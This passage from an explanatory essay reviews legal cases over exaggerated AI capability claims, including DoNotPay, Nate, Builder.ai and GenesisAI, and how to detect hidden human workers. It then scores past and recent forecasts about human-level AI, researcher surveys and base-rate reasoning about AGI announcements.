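According to the SEC, Kubient had not analysed any actual data to support its claim. But prosecutors described the conduct that led to the prison sentence as an accounting fraud, so this conviction is also weak evidence about how courts punish false claims of capability. Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

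Lies about finances are prominent in later prosecutions too. In November 2025 a federal judge in California sentenced the founder of a company that purported to sell AI software for automating business tasks to one year. Eslinger (2025), in *AI Startup CEO Gets 1-Year Sentence For $40M Fraud*, reports that the government called the fraud a "fake-it-til-you-make-it" scheme. In April 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed a 10-count indictment against executives of another AI automation company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) notes that the alleged lies, which have not been proven in court, concern the company's financial condition.

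When the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, in June 2024, the agency's head of enforcement called the scheme an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*. Prosecutors probably find false claims about revenue easier to prove than false claims about what software can do. A bank statement can show how much a customer paid, but a dispute over whether software "understands" video may need expert witnesses.

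### The robot lawyer and other advertisements

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

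The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay lacked evidence for comparing its service to a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that some claims were false or misleading, including one that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address. The order bars DoNotPay from advertising that an online product performs a professional service like a human unless it has evidence. In practice, the company would need something like a human baseline, which many announcements of human-level AI also lack.

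The FTC later finalised an order against IntelliVision over deceptive claims about its facial-recognition software. In 2025 it also acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC cited independent testing in which the tool was right 53% of the time on general text, barely better than chance.

Advertising law also applies to the leading developers. In an early ruling, a federal magistrate judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action against Anthropic to continue, finding its advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The dispute is over how much use of Claude came with expensive subscriptions, not what Claude can do.

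### How hidden workers come to light

In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna a life-size figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by clockwork. Known as the Turk, it toured Europe and later America and beat most of its opponents. A skilled player hid inside its cabinet, using a sliding seat to stay out of sight as the exhibitor opened one door after another.

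Edgar Allan Poe argued in an 1836 essay that a person was controlling the Turk, a chess-playing machine. He noticed that its moves took irregular amounts of time, and that one of the exhibitor's assistants was never visible while it played. He also argued that a true chess machine would always win, which is wrong because chess programs can lose. The son of the Turk's last owner published an account of how it worked in 1857. Irregular timing, missing people and insiders' accounts are still among the best ways to find hidden workers.

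Timing reveals hidden workers best when many requests arrive together. If ten workers each need two minutes to place an order and 200 orders arrive at once, the last one will take 40 minutes. Software can usually run many copies at once, so its delays should grow much less. The test is not conclusive, because software also slows down when overloaded, and today's agents can spend several minutes on a purchase without human help. An unusually fast answer can be stronger evidence that software did the work, since no person can write a page of working code in three seconds.

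Demonstrations are much weaker evidence, because the company knows who is watching. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during Nate's demonstrations and gave them the email addresses of potential investors, so that workers could complete the investors' orders promptly. One investor's employee made a successful test purchase and was convinced. A better test would have been an unannounced purchase from an account Nate did not recognise.

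Companies in other industries have staged demonstrations without hidden workers. Quinn Emanuel describes the SEC's case against Nikola, whose promotional video seemed to show a prototype vehicle driving along a road when, according to the SEC, it was rolling downhill.

Employees can reveal problems that a demonstration doesn't show. In June 2022, the technology news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI, and Nate then failed to complete another funding round. But most of Nate's employees could not see how well the AI worked, so their honest testimony might have supported the company. Internal records are usually the strongest evidence. An investor who had seen the automation dashboard and the contractors' invoices would have had reason to ask why an automated service needed hundreds of "purchasing assistants".

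Many AI companies employ people to label data, check answers or take over when the software fails, and this is not itself evidence of fraud. Legally, it matters whether the company's description of its product gives investors or customers a false impression of how much those people do.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London start-up that used software and human developers to build apps for customers, became insolvent in May 2025 after raising more than $450 million. According to press reports, it had told lenders to expect revenue of about $220 million for 2024 and later cut the figure to about $55 million. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts to inflate their sales. VerSe denied this. These reports would support a serious accusation about the company's finances, but they are not court findings.

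A different story spread much further. Social media posts, and then many news sites, said that 700 engineers in India had been posing as the company's AI assistant, Natasha. Former engineers disputed this. They told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that the company had built real AI tools and that its many developers were there to build customers' apps. Orosz had at first believed the story.

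Investors had reason to be careful as early as 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its work AI did. Critics should have been more careful in 2025, because the alleged inflation of revenue did not show that the AI was fake. The story about Natasha was easy to believe partly because Nate and Presto had made that kind of story familiar.

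### Has anyone been found liable for claiming AGI?

No court or regulator appears to have found a claim of AGI or near-AGI to be fraudulent. The nearest case is probably GenesisAI, a start-up that ran an online marketplace for AI models. Its chief executive, Archil Cheishvili, told investors on the fundraising site Netcapital that the company wanted to "lay a foundation for the creation of Artificial General Intelligence".

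The SEC sued GenesisAI and Cheishvili in August 2026, but over much more ordinary statements. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), they raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. They forecast revenue of up to $250 million for 2024, but the company took in about $40,000 that year. They also raised its stated valuation from $7.5 million to $204 million in under three years, and described non-binding memoranda as "partnerships". The SEC alleged only negligence. *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed to settle without admitting the allegations. If the court approves, Cheishvili will give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty.

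The SEC could check the revenue forecasts against the company's customer contracts, and the company had none. It had no similar way to check a wish to lay a foundation for AGI. The revenue chart carried a warning that the forecast was "not guaranteed", but the SEC still considered it misleading because the company had no reasonable basis for it. A company that gave investors a date for AGI could face the same objection if it had no research results to support the date, although there is more room for honest disagreement about the future of a new technology than about the future sales of a company without customers.

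Proving AGI fraud would require a more definite claim. If a company defined AGI as passing ten named tests and told investors that its system had passed them all, internal records showing that it had failed four would be strong evidence of fraud. Brockman and Huang gave no definition or threshold when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, so their statements are hard to prove false and even harder to prove dishonest. We can therefore infer little from the lack of rulings about how honest such claims have been. The founders who have admitted fraud were selling much narrower products, such as a video search engine and a detector of fake ad views.

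## How often have believers and doubters been wrong before?

Most people who have been wrong about AI were sincere, and many gave dates for their predictions. These predictions go back to the 1950s, so we can check how well believers and doubters have done.

### The early optimists

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, at a banquet for operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and transport. It appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Computers could already solve problems stated in exact numerical form, and Simon and Newell believed that rules of thumb, or heuristics, would let computers handle vaguer ones too. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions for the next ten years.

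| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | They did not |

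In 1996 an automated prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. If that result is too minor to count as "important", a later candidate is an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, in May 2026. The theorem prediction was therefore 29 or 59 years late. Simon also predicted that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date.

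In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a computer learned only to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, after about 50 attempts. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the later Mark I Perceptron as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. Today's language models are also neural networks, so Rosenblatt had a good idea, but the Navy expected far more than the evidence supported.

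Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". People often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced it to an essay from 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But Simon still expected machines to be technically capable of all this work by 1980, and they were not.

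In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would outdo the best human scientists by 1978. In 1970, he pushed his date back 16 years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### What Minsky did and did not say

In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, play office politics and tell jokes, then reach genius level within months. Darrach reports that many of Minsky's colleagues thought 15 years more realistic.

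The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, who denied saying it. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, yet the article opens with a detailed description of the robot pushing a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

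Minsky's own writing is better evidence than the Life quotation. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about 30 years, he was wrong, but much less badly than the Life quotation suggests.

The famous optimists were not typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, until after 2022.

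### Lighthill's review

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence research, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill thought automating practical tasks and using computers to study the brain were worthwhile, although progress had fallen short of what researchers had promised. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots and programs, which were supposed to connect those two lines of work.

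He blamed the disappointing results largely on the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, estimates that a typical position has about 30 legal moves in chess and 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead means considering 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers, but 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A program that did well on a small problem could fail completely on a larger one unless somebody gave it specific knowledge about where to look.

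According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. It restored funding in the 1980s. American military funding also fell in the 1970s, partly because a new law required the military to support research with a direct use. Historians disagree about how badly the field suffered. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

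Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1973, but the combinatorial explosion was less of a barrier than it seemed. Deep Blue got past it partly through speed, examining about 200 million chess positions a second. Later programs learned from experience which moves were worth considering. The researchers Lighthill reviewed had neither method, so a funder could reasonably have accepted his criticism and still paid for work on new ones.

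### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already made a broader attack on the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which describes a recurring pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1960, for example, the creator of a program that proved geometry theorems expected machines to be proving interesting theorems about numbers by 1963, but they were not. Also in 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat a chess program by Newell, Simon and a colleague in 35 moves.

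Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to Papert, who had arranged the match, Dreyfus lost badly. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack” (1967) annotated* preserves the game. When a newsletter printed it with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment, he objected that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

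His wording supports him, but he also made predictions. He said digital computers could handle chess, Go and difficult mathematical proofs only to a small extent. He called everyday language and the recognition of varied patterns "totally intractable" for them, and thought significant progress would require an entirely different sort of computer. Digital computers have since beaten the champions at chess and Go, proved major theorems and learned to translate between languages.

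Dreyfus was right about a harder problem, which researchers now call common sense. People betting on a horse race usually consider the horse's age, jockey and past results. Occasionally something else matters more, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner. People somehow notice the relevant fact without going through a list. A programmer cannot list every fact that might matter, and a program that checked them all would never finish.

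This was a serious problem for programs that depended on explicit rules and lists of facts. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Language models avoid the problem by learning from examples which details tend to matter, without anyone listing them. Since these models run on digital computers, Dreyfus was wrong to attribute the weakness he had correctly identified to the type of machine.

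Papert saw part of this mistake at the time. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as evidence that no method would work, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. By 2015 an ordinary smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s. But Papert was too optimistic, insisting in 1968 that there was "no stagnation", five years before Lighthill's report.

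Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did better than either man. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose parts had no easily described function individually but produced results together. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, although engineers build them in software on digital computers. Shannon also thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, but he gave no date, which made his prediction easier to get right.

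### Recent doubts that results overtook

In January 2022 Yann LeCun of Meta told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was common sense a language model could never learn from text. His example was that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. By 2023 chatbots could answer questions about this example correctly, though they still make mistakes about other physical situations.

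In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exams, and he bet that no AI would get A's on at least five of six such exams by early 2029. Only two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. When it appeared in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Fable could use tools, which can include web search, so some of the gain may come from better access to information.

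The early score was also low by design, because Phan and colleagues dropped candidate questions that the leading models answered correctly. A score of 8% on the remaining questions showed that experts could still find things the models did not know, but not how much the models knew overall or whether the gap would last. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so anyone who took the low score as evidence of a lasting limit was more confident than the people who made the exam.

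### Six forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Many forecasts from 2023 to 2025 are hard to score. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code. Other forecasts, such as Marcus and Brundage's main bet, are not due yet.

Each of the six forecasts in the table has a named source and terms clear enough to check against public results. The first three came from people who expected rapid progress, and the other three from people who expected AI to have difficulty. They are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they cannot show which side forecasts better overall.

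| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than the smartest human within two years | Wrong. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Wrong. The best scored about 75%, or 80% with several attempts per task |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Right, but much too cautious |
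| Terence Tao, November 2024 | FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| ARC Prize, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 could score below 30% on the next ARC puzzle set | Right. It scored 3% in May 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No system will do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2025 | Right, as far as anyone has shown |

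Musk's forecast failed because being smarter than every person requires breadth, not just success at mathematics or programming. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, missed by much less. Agents were within about ten points of its target by the forecast date, so the forecast would have only slightly misled anyone planning around it.

Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had seen a sample of the problems. He was probably right about how hard people would find them, but he was wrong to expect that difficulty to hold AI back for years.

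ARC Prize and Marcus did well by making forecasts of no more than a year about weaknesses that models already had. Such a forecast can be right even if the weakness later disappears. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the same ARC puzzles in November 2026, 18 months after o3 scored 3%.

### What surveys of researchers add

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of those who responded, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show when they expected AGI to arrive, though people often cite it as evidence that most experts doubt AGI is close. A researcher who expected AGI in five years through a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely".

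The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field. Academics also have less access to the largest models than researchers at the companies that build them, but they have less reason to promote those companies' plans.

A larger survey shows how much the wording matters. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022. Forecasts this unstable are a poor basis for confidence in any particular date.

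### If every earlier claim was false

Some doubters argue that the latest claim of human-level AI must be wrong because all the earlier ones were. They are relying on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. A base rate is a sensible starting point when a claim comes with little other evidence. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes is 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty false claims, the next would have a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 5%.

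The rule assumes that the claims are similar and that each is a separate piece of evidence, which is doubtful here. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. People who talk to each other often share mistakes, so the 65 forecasts may amount to far fewer independent ones. The AI boom of the early 1980s, when McDermott warned colleagues about a coming "AI winter", was mainly about narrow commercial programs, so its collapse is weak evidence about claims of AGI.

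If AGI ever arrives, every earlier announcement of its arrival will have been false. An unbroken record of false announcements is therefore consistent with AGI being a year away, a century away or impossible.

Direct tests can outweigh the base rate. Suppose a real AGI would pass a set of tests 90% of the time, and a lesser machine only 1% of the time. Someone who initially gives a claim of AGI a 5% chance puts the odds at 1 to 19. A pass is 90 times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 90 to 19, a probability of about 83%. Someone who started at 50% would now be at about 99%. If the machine fails, the first person drops to about 0.5% and the second to about 9%. Either result brings their estimates, which began 45 points apart, much closer together.

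The weak point is the assumption that a machine without human breadth would pass only 1% of the time. Such a machine may pass quite often if developers can train for the test or if the test covers only one kind of skill. A pass then changes the odds much less, leaving them closer to the base rate.

In 1957 Simon's listeners had little to judge his predictions by except how often similar predictions had come true. He told them that he could not present the detailed evidence in his speech and that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. Outsiders tested GPT-6 Astra on new puzzles, freelance projects and office work within weeks of its release. Its poor results on real work are a much better reason to reject the AGI claims of September 2026 than Simon's missed deadlines are.

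Conversable Economist observes that overoptimism in 1957 suggests leading experts can be too excited to see how much work remains, although it does not prove today's optimism unfounded. A forecast of AGI within two years therefore deserves some skepticism even when an expert makes it, and more if that expert has been wrong about earlier dates.

Doubters' past mistakes do not prove that every remaining gap will close. People remember the "impossible" tasks that machines later mastered, such as chess and Go, but those games have clear rules and a definite winner, and learning a job over several months does not. Whether machines can learn a job that way depends on how experiments with lasting memory turn out, and the many failed predictions about other tasks are weak evidence about that.
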